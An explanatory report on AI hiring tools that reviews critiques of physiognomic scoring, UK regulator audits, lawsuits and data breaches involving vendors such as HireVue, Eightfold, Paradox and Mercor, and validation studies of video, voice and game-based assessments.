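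Stark and Hutson (2022) note in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* that systems which infer character from the body mostly do not aim to establish who someone is. A hiring tool can rate an applicant's smile without knowing their name, whereas a passport check matches their face only to confirm their identity.

### Signs and samples

Psychologists who study hiring also sort evidence into signs and samples, a distinction Paul Wernimont and John Campbell made in 1968. Documents and recordings can each be either. A sign indicates an underlying quality, such as intelligence or extraversion, that in theory goes with good work. A sample is a piece of the work itself or of something very like it. For a typist, a typing test is a sample and a questionnaire about tidiness is a sign.

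Wernimont and Campbell argued that samples predict better because of behavioral consistency, according to *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors*. This is the idea that what people do now is a good guide to what they will do later in similar conditions. The more closely a test matches the later task, the better it should predict performance.

Universities have tried this with admissions. In *Admission testing for higher education*, Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro (2018) studied applicants to a Dutch psychology program who had to read two chapters of a first-year textbook and then take an exam like the first-year one. Such tests do not always work well. In earlier research they review, one test correlated at 0.49 with first-year grades in psychology, but two medical school tests with rather low reliability correlated at only about 0.2.

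It can also be unclear what a sample measures. Niessen and colleagues expected scores on their test to reflect cognitive ability but found no relationship. *A trial studying approach to predict college achievement* argues that if a test reliably samples the behavior of interest, nobody needs to know which traits lie behind it, and the people who take the test can see its relevance. That seems right as long as the sample is representative, but a timed coding exercise with a stranger watching may partly measure nerves.

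HireVue has sold both coding exercises and smile measurement, which differ more from each other than either does from a résumé. An employer can test whether the program from a coding exercise works, and the applicant can find out which test it failed. Using a smile to judge a programmer assumes that raised lip corners show enthusiasm, that people are as enthusiastic in the office as they look on a webcam, and that enthusiastic programmers write better software. If one of these assumptions is false, the score is worthless, and no one could tell from the score alone.

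A résumé has something in common with both samples and signs. "Built the payment system at my last company" describes past work, so it is close to a sample if it is true. A good history degree is a sign when the job is programming. The exercise and the smile were both collected by a computer but have little else in common.

Whether a test is a fair sample of the work also depends on the job. Receptionists have to greet people pleasantly, so a role-play with an annoyed visitor could be a fair sample of their work, though smiling at a webcam while answering preset questions is less like it. Games also vary in how closely they resemble the job. The vendor HR Avatar has built cartoon simulations of customer-service work, which are much closer to samples of that work than a game about inflating a balloon for pretend money.

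### The charge of pseudo-science

Critics object most to software that reads signs from the body. Sloane and colleagues examine each tool's "epistemological roots", meaning where the belief behind it came from. One of their examples is a tool that rates trustworthiness from the emotions it detects in a video interview. This approach rests on the assumptions that expressions or dilated pupils reveal what a person feels and that those feelings predict conduct at work. Sloane and colleagues say the first assumption has largely failed to show scientific validity.

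An audit limited to bias would miss this fault. With enough applicants, a tool that scored them at random would select every group at about the same rate, so its impact ratios would be close to 1. The tool would look very fair even though its scores would give the employer no information about the applicants.

In a matrix for auditors, Sloane and colleagues trace coding tests to vocational aptitude testing, and automated personality profiles to the theory of stable personality types. They trace Pymetrics's games to eugenics, through the idea that tests can reveal innate ability. This last link is the most open to challenge, because a vendor can use a game to predict performance without believing that ability is inborn, and a method rooted in eugenics may still work.

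The history is more useful as a guide to what needs testing. Sloane and colleagues point out that a tool built on the assumption that personality is stable should give the same person the same result when only the circumstances change. An outsider can check this without seeing any code, as the journalists more or less did in their bookshelf test.

Stark and Hutson make a broader accusation of physiognomy, the practice of inferring character from outward appearance. They define "physiognomic AI" as software that infers or ranks things like people's character, capabilities and future prospects from their physical or behavioral characteristics. Hiring has some close historical parallels. In the 1870s the American phrenologist Lorenzo Niles Fowler recommended his method for choosing servants. Two decades earlier, the newspaper editor Horace Greeley had argued that railroads would have fewer accidents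 if they selected trainmen by phrenology.

Stark and Hutson discuss these alongside the vendor 8 and Above, later called Inclusive.hr, which claimed it could tell from a 30-second video how "adventurous" or "cultured" an applicant was. They argue that such words don't describe fixed qualities and have little to do with suitability for a job, and that facial expressions are practically useless for judging either the qualities or the suitability.

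They also argue that better data would not fix the tools, because judging character from external characteristics is unjust and cannot be done reliably, so more data would only mean more surveillance. To those who hope software could correct human prejudice, they reply that phrenologists also believed they were making criminal justice fairer.

The claim that inferring personality from faces is impossible and the claim that it is unjust need separate arguments. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues mention research linking facial features to personality, with effects that tend to be small. If even a small effect is real, "impossible" is too strong. The objection that the practice is unjust would still hold, even if the effect were somewhat larger, because people can do little about their faces and a weak average tendency is almost no help in judging one applicant.

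The definition is also very wide. Taken literally, it covers a coding exercise, because the exercise infers a capability from behavior, although Stark and Hutson elsewhere tie the behavior they mean to the body, as with gait or voice. They expect critics to accuse them of lumping harmless technologies together with harmful ones, and respond that many common technologies do rely on physiognomic principles. That fairly describes a smile score, but it is hard to see how it applies to a coding exercise, where a program passes or fails its tests.

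Vendors often respond to worries about discrimination by promising that their software ignores race and gender. Drage and Mackereth examined this promise in the marketing of HireVue, myInterview and Retorio. Retorio called its models "blind to age, gender, or skin color". The company said it compared groups' average personality scores and would adjust for any significant difference.

Drage and Mackereth object that a vendor cannot remove race and gender like items from a file. They affect which jobs people have been able to get, how they have learned to speak, and how others interpret the same gesture. They also affect an employer's picture of a good employee, which the tool then uses as its standard. A model that never receives anyone's gender could still favor the speaking style common among the men who already do the job. Equalizing the group averages would not change what the model rewards.

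This is a strong argument against the claim of neutrality. It is a weaker argument against recordings in particular, since Amazon's tool learned its bias from CVs, although a video gives a model many more traces to learn from. Drage and Mackereth studied promotional material and did not test how the software works. They also do not deny that such tools may help some employers hire a more diverse workforce.

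### The case for the newer data

Defenders of these tools start with the faults of the résumés they replace. A résumé is a proxy too, and Sloane and colleagues agree that its history as a "reasonable proxy" needs examining. Hudson Solutions' *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection* reproduces a ranking by Sackett and colleagues in which years of experience, among the easiest things to read off a résumé, correlate at only 0.07 with job performance. Applicants can also exaggerate on a résumé or pay someone to improve it. Unpaid internships look good on a résumé, but they are open mainly to people who can afford to work for nothing.

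In a standard task, a person with no contacts gets the same question as everyone else. A Unilever executive quoted in HireVue's marketing said Unilever had been "hiring based solely on experience" and wanted to screen for potential as well. Unlike an ordinary interview, a recorded one also lets several people judge the same answer without having been in the room.

Vendors also present their products as more pleasant versions of established tests. HireVue's *Digital Video and Game Based Assessments Psychometrics and Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts them with "clunky and restrictive questionnaire formats". Mondragon (2021), in *HireVue's Assessment Science*, describes the company's games as modeled on psychometric tests. Performance may be harder to fake than questionnaire answers, since anyone can tick "I am always punctual". Niessen and colleagues think performance-based tests might therefore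 capture personality traits that applicants can misreport.

All this is a good reason to distrust résumés, but it supports some replacements much more than others. Setting everyone the same coding exercise is fairer than comparing their universities because the exercise resembles the job. Measuring everyone's smile the same way is consistent, but smiles are irrelevant to most jobs. The same task may also be harder for an applicant who has a slow connection or shares a bedroom, and AI interviewers do not ask everyone the same questions.

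Any dispute about an established test also applies to a tool modeled on it. In *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007), five former journal editors discussed what the article calls numerous potential problems with using personality tests in hiring. Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues, three of whom worked for the test publisher Hogan, conceded in 2016 that the new tools had not yet shown validity comparable with the old ones. They also warned that people may consent to the use of their data without understanding the consequences.

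### Differences of kind, degree and use

Two of the proposed differences are differences in kind. First, applicants assert their statements and can stand by them, whereas a machine measures their pauses and reaction times. Second, faces and voices provide lasting identification, unlike words. Neither difference separates documents from newer tools exactly, since some résumés include photographs and Evolv analyzed which browsers applicants used, but recordings and games yield machine measurements or lasting identifiers much more often than documents do.

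Recordings, chats and gameplay differ from submitted documents in degree: how much applicants can edit them, how much they reveal traits applicants can't control, and how much the room or device affects them. Résumés have all three problems to some extent. The difference is largest for video and smaller for typed chats, which are in most respects more like a form than a filmed interview.

Whether anyone can verify the evidence or dispute an error depends mainly on how the employer uses it. An employer can treat a video as a spoken résumé and check the applicant's account of past work, or run the same file through a model that scores the applicant's confidence. Only the first use gives the applicant a claim they can support with evidence. With either use, the risk of identification begins when the camera records a face and lasts as long as anyone keeps the file.

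## What inspections, lawsuits and security failures have shown

Some of what vendors do with applicants' data has become public only because a regulator inspected them, an applicant sued or someone broke into their systems.

### The British audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data-protection law, audited companies that build or supply AI recruitment tools. Its auditors read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed privacy and technical staff. The ICO published the combined results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) without naming any vendor.

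The audits covered games, psychometric tests, written answers, interview transcripts, and tools that inferred personality from the language, tone and content of video interviews. The ICO left out biometric processing, such as emotion detection from video, and generative AI, such as chatbots, so the results don't cover software that scores facial expressions or AI interviewers that run on large language models.

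The ICO made 296 recommendations. The vendors accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part, so they evidently disputed little of what the auditors found.

Almost all the vendors had trained and tested their tools on candidates' data they already held from their work for employers. They had usually anonymized the data or replaced names with codes first. Data with coded names still fall under data-protection law, because someone with the key can reverse the coding. In several cases vendors also used the data to develop other products. Many could not show that these new uses were compatible with their original purpose for collecting the data, and their privacy policies did not always mention the new uses.

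Most vendors trained one central model on data from all their customers. The ICO considers a vendor the controller for this training, even if it is only a processor when it scores applicants for an employer. If HireVue trains new models on live applicants' data, as its buyer's guide allows, its description of itself as a processor would fit only part of its work. Some vendors avoided the problem by building a separate version of the tool for each employer and training it only on data from that employer's candidates.

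When candidates tried to find out more, one vendor that scored written interview answers referred them to the employers' privacy policies, which referred them back to the vendor's.

The ICO found indefinite retention at vendors that had built large databases of potential candidates, mostly from job-networking sites, social media and data brokers, but did not find it for interview recordings. Several of these vendors planned to keep profiles forever. Another promised to delete profiles after a year but restarted that period whenever it updated one, so in practice it kept most of its database indefinitely. Most vendors let the employer decide how long to keep data, and employers usually chose one or two years after the vacancy closed.

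### Gender and ethnicity guessed from names

Several vendors predicted candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from just a name. Most did so to check their tools for bias without asking candidates. The ICO objected that candidates often did not know about the guesses and could not see them, and that vendors often had no lawful basis for making them. The vendor with the one-year clock also let recruiters use the guesses to filter people in or out of a list of suggested candidates.

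The ICO also considered the guesses too inaccurate for checking bias. Such errors tend to hide disparities. In a hypothetical case, equal numbers of men and women apply, and a tool passes 60% of the men and 42% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.70. The vendor guesses gender from names and gets a fifth of each group wrong. The pass rate is 56.4% among the people it counts as men and 45.6% among those it counts as women. The vendor calculates a ratio of 0.81 and concludes that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

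An error rate of one in five is high for guessing gender, and ethnicity can be harder to guess. The vendors could estimate ethnicity only in broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and they could not estimate disability at all.

One games vendor had a better method. It sent candidates an optional survey after the assessment and used their answers to make its training and testing data representative. It put the profiles of people who didn't answer into a third dataset, which it used to test the tool again.

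The quality of other testing varied just as much. Some games vendors checked the validity of every data point before launch and had psychologists compare groups' scores after each recruitment campaign. Another had not reviewed its assessment of privacy risks since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool. A third company launched a grading tool with no accuracy test planned, reasoning that the tool was "at least better than random". The ICO tolerated this because the grades were only indicative and recruiters could change them, but said it would not usually be enough for a tool that makes decisions by itself.

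The auditors saw internal documents, so their report is strong evidence that these practices existed. It is weaker evidence of how common they are, because the vendors had agreed to take part and the ICO mostly describes its findings with words such as "most" and "several" instead of counts.

### What employers told the regulator

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO went on to talk to more than 30 employers that used, or had used, automated recruitment tools. It published the results in *Recruitment rewired* on March 31, 2026 (Carter, 2026).

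The ICO's main conclusion was that many employers were probably letting software make decisions alone, often without realizing it. These employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but no one gave meaningful attention to every candidate, particularly those they rejected. So they lacked the safeguards that British law requires for fully automated decisions.

An example in the chapter *Key findings* shows why this happens. A company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs, and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. If all 10,000 applicants took it and a recruiter spent five minutes on each result, the reviews would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, and an employer that buys a tool to avoid this work is unlikely to do it.

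The employers used many of the kinds of tool the ICO had audited, including games, scored transcripts and software that predicted personality from the language, tone and content of speech. Many employers had not fully assessed whether their process was fair or produced biased results, although a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias.

The ICO saw no employer using AI on biometric data, for example to detect emotions in video interviews. But it described its work as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", and an employer using AI this way would have had good reason not to volunteer, so the finding is only mildly reassuring. The ICO named no employers or tools and did not study what happened to applicants, so it could identify potential harms but not actual ones. The benefits in the report, such as faster hiring and better retention, are also based on what employers told the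 ICO.

### Faces and voices in Illinois

Lawsuits name companies, but a complaint contains only what the plaintiffs believe and hope to prove. They usually write it before seeing any of the company's records.

Kristen Deyerler applied for a job at Varsity Tutors in September 2019 and interviewed through HireVue. In *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022), a proposed class action in an Illinois court, she alleged that HireVue had scanned the geometry of her face to produce a score, without the written consent that the state's biometric privacy law requires. She also alleged that HireVue had passed facial data to other companies, such as data-storage vendors.

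Deyerler's lawyers cited a HireVue white paper for the claim that each interview contained "thousands of data points", and a Washington Post article for the claim that facial expressions could make up 29% of a candidate's score. They reasoned that HireVue must have measured her face, since software can't rate expressions without doing so. That reasoning is sound for any interview HireVue scored on expressions, and hers took place six months before the company removed visual analysis from new assessments. But HireVue also hosted interviews that only people judged, as in OPM's pilot, and the complaint includes no evidence about which kind she had.

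HireVue addressed this point after the case moved to federal court and five more applicants joined. It argued that nine of the ten interviews at issue had not collected visual data from the participants, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). "Visual data" could mean the video itself or the measurements that software extracts from it, and an interview can produce video without producing measurements.

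In February 2024 the court allowed the case to continue. At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling did not establish whether HireVue had scanned anyone's face.

Two years later, three applicants dropped a suit against HireVue in the same federal court, Bloomberg Law reported in *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). This was very probably the end of Deyerler's case, since the defendant and the law were the same and the applicants had already amended their complaint twice. Deyerler's case originally had six applicants and concerned only facial data, whereas these three also accused HireVue of collecting voice data.

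The judge had refused to dismiss the amended complaint two months earlier, so the case did not end with a court rejecting the applicants' claims. Both sides signed the dismissal, which is consistent with a private settlement but does not prove one.

### Expression tracking in Massachusetts

Massachusetts bans employers from using lie detectors in hiring and requires them to say so on job applications. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, Brendan Baker argued that this law covered a HireVue interview he took when applying to the pharmacy chain CVS. He alleged that the interview included questions about integrity, and that software from the facial-analysis company Affectiva tracked applicants' expressions, eye contact and voices to help judge their honesty.

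In February 2024 a federal judge allowed Baker's claim about the missing notice to go ahead. The parties settled later that year, so the court never decided whether the software was a lie detector or whether it had tracked Baker's face. Baker applied in 2021, after HireVue had removed visual analysis from new assessments, so whether the software tracked faces may have depended on when HireVue built the assessment CVS was using.

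### A complaint about deafness and accent

In March 2025 the ACLU's Colorado branch filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit with state and federal civil-rights agencies, on behalf of an Indigenous, deaf Intuit employee who had applied for a promotion. According to the ACLU, she had to take an automated video interview, and Intuit refused her request for a human captioner. Intuit then turned her down and advised her to practice "active listening". The ACLU argued that the software probably put her at a disadvantage, because speech recognition performs worse for deaf speakers and for people with nonstandard accents.

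Intuit and HireVue rejected the complaint. HireVue said that Intuit had not used any of its AI assessments in the interview.

The complaint makes two claims that need different evidence. Emails between the woman and Intuit could show whether she asked for a captioner and how the company replied. An interview without usable captions may be unfair to a deaf applicant even if a person judges it. The claim about her accent requires proof that software transcribed her speech and that someone used the result. HireVue's logs could settle that quickly, because they would contain any transcript and score.

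### Profiles that applicants never supplied

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik applied for jobs at companies that used Eightfold, a platform that ranks applicants, and filed *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) in a California court in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold collects information applicants never included in their applications, such as social media profiles, location data, and internet and device activity. They say it uses this information to build hidden profiles and score people from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". The labels it gives applicants include "team player" and "introvert", according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the case, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

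Their case rests mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that gives people a right to see and correct reports that outside companies compile about them for employers. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's scores are such reports, and that the company should have let applicants check them. They do not need to prove that a score was biased or even wrong.

The plaintiffs draw some of their best evidence from Eightfold's own marketing. In the complaint, they quote the company as saying that its system uses more than 1.5 billion data points and the profiles of more than a billion people, and that it analyzes public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. When the suit became public, Eightfold told reporters that it does not scrape social media and uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

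The two accounts may partly concern different uses of data. A vendor can train a model on a billion other people's careers and then score Kistler using only her own application. It can also look her up online and add what it finds to her profile. The marketing material is good evidence that Eightfold has a very large database, but does not show what went into either plaintiff's profile. The plaintiffs say applicants have no way to find out.

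Eightfold moved the case to federal court on March 2, 2026, according to a timeline from AI CERTs, a certification company. On October 1, Mills (2026) still treated the case as undecided in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

### McDonald's applicants' chats

Many McDonald's restaurants screen applicants through Olivia, a chatbot built by the vendor Paradox. In the summer of 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into its system by guessing the password "123456". They found that the weakness exposed 64 million records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers (Krebs on Security, 2025). The chatbot also asks applicants which shifts they prefer (Croft, 2025). News reports cited by Communications of the ACM also listed home addresses and personality tests.

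Paradox confirmed the break-in but described a much smaller problem. The password belonged to an old test account, and a separate flaw gave the researchers access to chat records. Paradox said most of those records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. The researchers had downloaded seven records, five of which included candidates' personal details. In a July 9 blog post quoted by Krebs on Security, the company wrote that no one had logged into the account since 2019 before the researchers used it, and that its own records showed no other outsider using it.

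These accounts are consistent, because the researchers counted the records that an intruder could have reached, while the company counted those that somebody did reach. Neither figure is a count of people, since one applicant can have several chats and some records had no applicant attached. McDonald's also stressed that the researchers had viewed only five records. But the two researchers meant no harm, and a thief with the same access would have had no reason to stop at five.

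Krebs on Security also found that malware on the device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam had stolen hundreds of passwords in June 2025. Some were for the Paradox accounts of other large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox said that few of these passwords still worked. The stolen data also included the developer's login for the company's central sign-on system, with a browser cookie set to expire in December 2025. Krebs on Security did not report that anyone had used these credentials to take applicants' data.

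Paradox had passed two recognized security audits in 2019, so an employer that asked only for certificates would have found nothing wrong. The company's later penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, missed the flaw. Paradox explained that in 2019 its contractors did not have to meet the same standards as its own staff.

A break-in like this is firm evidence of what a vendor stored. Vendors can leave a type of data out of a privacy notice, but they can't easily deny having it once someone else has a copy. Stored data may still play no part in hiring decisions. The McDonald's records show that Paradox kept applicants' chats, but not whether software used an applicant's preferred shifts or personality test to reject them.

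### Mercor and the interview videos

A 2026 breach at Mercor may have exposed recorded interviews. The startup uses AI to interview people for contract work, much of it producing training data for AI companies. In late March, hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a software tool that many companies use, and used it to get into Mercor's systems. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor confirmed that an intruder had access between March 24 and 30 and downloaded personal information.

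The hacking group Lapsus$ said it had taken about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, including 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats. The samples the group released reportedly included two videos of Mercor's AI talking with contractors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions, some of which alleged that the breach had exposed interview recordings and facial biometric data, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

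Mercor has not publicly confirmed that the thieves took interview recordings. Its letters told each person which of their data the thieves had downloaded, but that part is blanked out in the copy Massachusetts published. Mercor (2026) said in a public statement that sensitive information was affected for "only a very limited subset" of the nearly five million people on its platform, whom it calls experts.

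The hackers' figure and Mercor's statement could both be accurate. If a 20-minute interview takes up 200 megabytes, 3 terabytes would hold about 15,000 interviews, or fewer if identity documents filled part of the space. If each interview were with a different person, 15,000 interviews would cover 0.3% of five million people.

Some plaintiffs also claim that Mercor used interview recordings to train AI systems without telling people clearly enough. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The two sample videos, if genuine, show that Mercor kept recordings of conversations with its AI, but not whether it used them for training.

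Lapsus$ said it had also taken 939 gigabytes of source code. If that is true and the code includes the interviewer's grading instructions, the group may know more about how Mercor scores people than the people it interviewed do.

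## Validation studies of faces, voices, chats and games

A court file or a stolen recording can show what data a vendor holds about an applicant, but not whether a score computed from those data is valid. To test validity, researchers compare scores with a label, such as a rating, a test result or job performance. Employers care most about job performance, but researchers mostly have observers' ratings because performance data require an employer's help and often months of waiting. For ratings, they can pay students to watch videos.

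### Why agreement with raters is not enough

*Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, by Liu, McNeney and five colleagues at Amazon, is one of the few studies with both kinds of label. Recent hires at a large technology company listened to five workplace scenarios and spoke their responses. Forty psychologists rated the recordings for skills such as active listening and decision-making. A language model then learned to reproduce the average ratings from transcripts.

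On recordings not used in training, the model's scores correlated with the psychologists' at 0.66 to 0.74, depending on the skill. But for the 290 people whose managers had also rated their work, the model's overall score correlated with job performance at only 0.12, and the psychologists' own scores at 0.13. The model had learned to judge people much as the psychologists did, but those judgments barely predicted job performance. With a correlation of 0.12, someone in the top half of scores has about a 54% chance of being in the top half for performance.

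The true relation is probably stronger, because everyone in the study had already passed the company's selection tests, which narrows the range of scores, and because managers' ratings contain errors. Liu and colleagues adjusted for both and estimated an overall correlation of 0.23, but the adjustment relies on an assumed figure for how consistently managers rate people.

Some arithmetic shows why agreement with raters says so little by itself. Suppose a tool correlates with raters at *a*, and the raters correlate with job performance at *b*. The tool's own correlation with performance can then lie anywhere in this range:

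ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With *a* at 0.66 and *b* at 0.32, the tool's correlation with performance could be anywhere from −0.50 to 0.92, so it has to be measured directly. If the tool predicts performance only through what the raters also noticed, the correlation would be 0.66 × 0.32, or 0.21.

The ratings may also be less reliable than reported. Two psychologists picked at random agreed only weakly about any one person, with a reliability of 0.21 to 0.29. Averaging several ratings raises reliability, and the standard formula for *k* raters is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where *r* is the reliability of one. For an *r* of 0.27 and six raters, it gives 0.69. Liu and colleagues report 0.94, the formula's result for all 40 raters in the pool. No participant had more than six, so the published figure probably overstates the reliability of the labels.

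### Personality in recorded interviews

*Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough academic test of personality scoring. The researchers collected 1,073 mock interviews, 324 from online workers and the rest from students. They computed features from the words, voice and face, and used models to predict the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Each trait had two labels, one from the speaker's own questionnaire and one from several observers who watched the video.

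The models correlated with the observers' ratings at 0.40 on average, and with the questionnaires at 0.12. This gap is not very surprising, since the models and the observers worked from the same material, while the speakers knew much about themselves that a few minutes of video didn't show. The observers' ratings also differed from the speakers' own, correlating at just 0.09 for conscientiousness, the trait employers tend to want most. A vendor that says its tool measures conscientiousness therefore needs to say whether the tool reproduces observers' ratings or people's ratings of themselves.

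Agreement with observers varied widely by trait, averaging 0.65 for extraversion, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.27 for emotional stability. Observers can see and hear whether someone is outgoing, but they have trouble telling calm people from people who are hiding their nerves.

Some vendors let employers write their own interview questions, so Hickman and colleagues also tested each model on interviews with different questions. Average agreement with the observers fell only slightly, to 0.37. Agreement with the questionnaires, already poor, fell below 0.10.

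Another 99 students recorded the same interview twice, about two weeks apart on average. The observer-trained models' scores for the two recordings correlated at 0.50. If scores followed a bell curve and the pass mark were at the middle of the group, about one student in three would pass once and fail once. That share would be one in four for extraversion, where the correlation was 0.70, and 43% for emotional stability, where it was 0.23. Chance alone would produce 50%.

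An even stricter test used one model to score the first interview and another to score the second, with the two models trained on different people to measure the same trait. The scores correlated at 0.66 for extraversion but at 0.05 for emotional stability. Two vendors could therefore each sell an "emotional stability" score that did well in the vendor's own tests, yet rank the same applicants in almost unrelated orders.

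Hickman and colleagues had no job performance data, so they used students' self-reported school results. Among students in one sample, conscientiousness scores from models trained on the other two samples correlated with high-school grades at 0.11 and 0.21. Adding all five trait scores to the questionnaire and observer ratings explained another 2% to 3% of the variation in those grades. This is some evidence that the scores reflect more than how people come across on camera, though high-school grades are past results and very different from job performance.

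In the two student samples, researchers discarded 79 of 828 interviews because of technical faults such as missing sound. They can leave these people out of a study, but an employer has to score them, interview them again or turn them away.

### How good the newest labels are

In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) recorded 646 American adults applying for a fictitious management traineeship. Twelve raters with nine hours of training judged the applicants' personalities on the six traits of the HEXACO model. Five professional recruiters judged overall interview performance and four job-related competencies, such as integrity and collegiality.

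The personality raters were fairly consistent. On questions written to bring out a particular trait, their reliability ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 on a measure that counts differences in harshness between raters as error. On the same measure, the recruiters reached only 0.38 for overall interview performance, or 0.58 if harshness is ignored and only the order of the candidates counts. The recruiters gave five separate ratings, but statistically these reflected a single underlying impression, so a tool trained on them would produce scores for "integrity" and "collegiality" that largely repeated each other.

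Recruiters' ratings also varied with applicants' education, which accounted for up to about 6% of the variation, and gender, which accounted for up to 3%. Ethnicity had no clear effect, but most participants were White and the analysis combined the smaller ethnic groups. The recruiters weren't necessarily biased, since education may well improve interview answers, but a model trained on their ratings would probably learn these differences either way.

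*Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), by Koutsoumpis and colleagues, describes a study in which 710 participants recorded answers to questions about extraversion and conscientiousness. The researchers also collected attractiveness ratings and noted professional attire and audio quality. These data help to check whether a conscientiousness score partly reflects how a participant dressed or how clear the recording was.

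### HireVue's study of its own tool

The best evidence linking recorded interviews to job performance comes from a vendor. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) has five authors, four of whom worked for HireVue. The study tested models that scored 15 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving, from transcripts alone. The recordings came from real applicants, whereas most academic studies use students.

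Thirty trained evaluators supplied the labels by rating nearly 2,500 answers each. The models' scores correlated with the evaluators' ratings at 0.66 on average. When applicants were assessed on the same competency again, on average about six weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.72. If the pass mark were set at the middle score, about a quarter of them would get a different result the second time.

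HireVue then compared scores with the performance of 1,124 people at five employers. Before any statistical adjustment, the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 and averaged 0.24. The employers measured performance quite differently. A healthcare company's call center used customers' answers to a three-question satisfaction survey. At a manufacturer, supervisors rated maintenance workers on a three-point scale after three months, and the interview score came from a single question about safety.

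An average of 0.24 means a person in the top half of scores has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for performance. Liff and colleagues compare it with 0.32 for structured interviews scored by people, a figure from a meta-analysis, which pools many earlier studies. The comparison is rough because the jobs and employers differ and because people did not score the same five sets of interviews. Human raters might have done better or worse than the software on these answers.

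Scores for the 15 competencies overlapped heavily, with an average correlation of 0.58 between different competencies. An employer that buys five competency scores therefore gets much less than five separate pieces of information. The "communication" score correlated more strongly with the other competencies than with the evaluators' ratings of communication.

Liff and colleagues report group differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Negative values mean that women, a minority group or people over 40 scored lower. *d* ranged from −0.14 to 0.06 in the training sample and from −0.20 to 0.10 across the employers with demographic data. These gaps are small, but a strict pass mark can turn them into larger differences in pass rates. If an employer passes the top 20% of the higher-scoring group and scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.14 gives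 an impact ratio of about 0.82, and a *d* of −0.20 gives 0.74.

HireVue used software to estimate the gender, race and age of applicants in its training sample from still images taken from their videos, because it did not have the applicants' own answers. An earlier study had found that these estimates were right 99% of the time for gender, 91% for age group and 87% for race. HireVue therefore analyzed applicants' faces to check and adjust its models, even though the models did not score faces. Such estimates may also be how a company that never collects dates of birth can report how many people in a rating study were over 40.

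When software assigns people to the wrong group, gaps between groups look smaller, as in the British audits. If two groups were the same size and the software put 13% of each into the other, a true *d* of −0.19 would be measured as −0.14.

Amazon's tool showed larger gaps. White participants outscored Asian participants by 0.50 standard deviations on the computer's scores and by 0.43 on the psychologists'. If the pass mark admitted the top 20% of White applicants, a gap of 0.50 would give an impact ratio of about 0.45. Women outscored men by 0.36. Liu and colleagues found no sign that the scores predicted performance differently for different groups, but they estimated that their test had at most a 41% chance of detecting a small effect.

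### What voice and face add to the words

One way to compare words, voice and face is to look at how much weight a finished model gives each. In the 2021 personality study by Hickman and colleagues, words had over 80% of the weight for agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. For conscientiousness, words had 54%, the voice 36% and the face 9%. Extraversion was the only trait for which the voice had more weight than words, with 38% for the voice, 34% for words and 28% for the face. In all three samples, people got higher extraversion scores if they talked more, louder and faster, and if their smiles varied more.

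These shares are not very stable. In the extraversion models, words carried 17.5% of the weight in one sample and 60% in another. As with HireVue's facial scoring, a large weight also doesn't prove that an input is needed.

The better test is to build models with and without each input and compare their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did this with many published models, using the trained raters' judgments of four traits as labels. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the model's scores and the raters', so lower is better.

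Two of the video models had identical errors on all four traits, to three decimal places. Most likely, both had learned only to give everyone the average score, so their error, 0.214, is a useful baseline.

| Input | Lowest average error | Improvement on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 0.190 | 11% |
| Video images only | 0.161 | 25% |
| Words only | 0.125 | 42% |
| Combined inputs | 0.123 | 43% |

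The images clearly contain something raters respond to, but nearly all of it is also in the words. The difference between 0.125 and 0.123 is too small to mean much, since it comes from 130 people and from picking the best of several models in each row. The gain was again in extraversion, where the best combined model had an error of 0.111, compared with 0.149 for the best text model. For agreeableness, the combined models did worse than the best text model, so the additional inputs may have just added noise.

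Wang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *E-AVI*, found a larger contribution from sound and video. Their system writes timestamped observations about the words, voice and video, then scores the interview from both those observations and the recording. On a public set of 2,011 recorded answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human ratings. (A rank correlation compares the order of the candidates and ignores the size of the gaps between them.) The correlation fell to 0.44 without text, 0.46 without sound and 0.49 without video.

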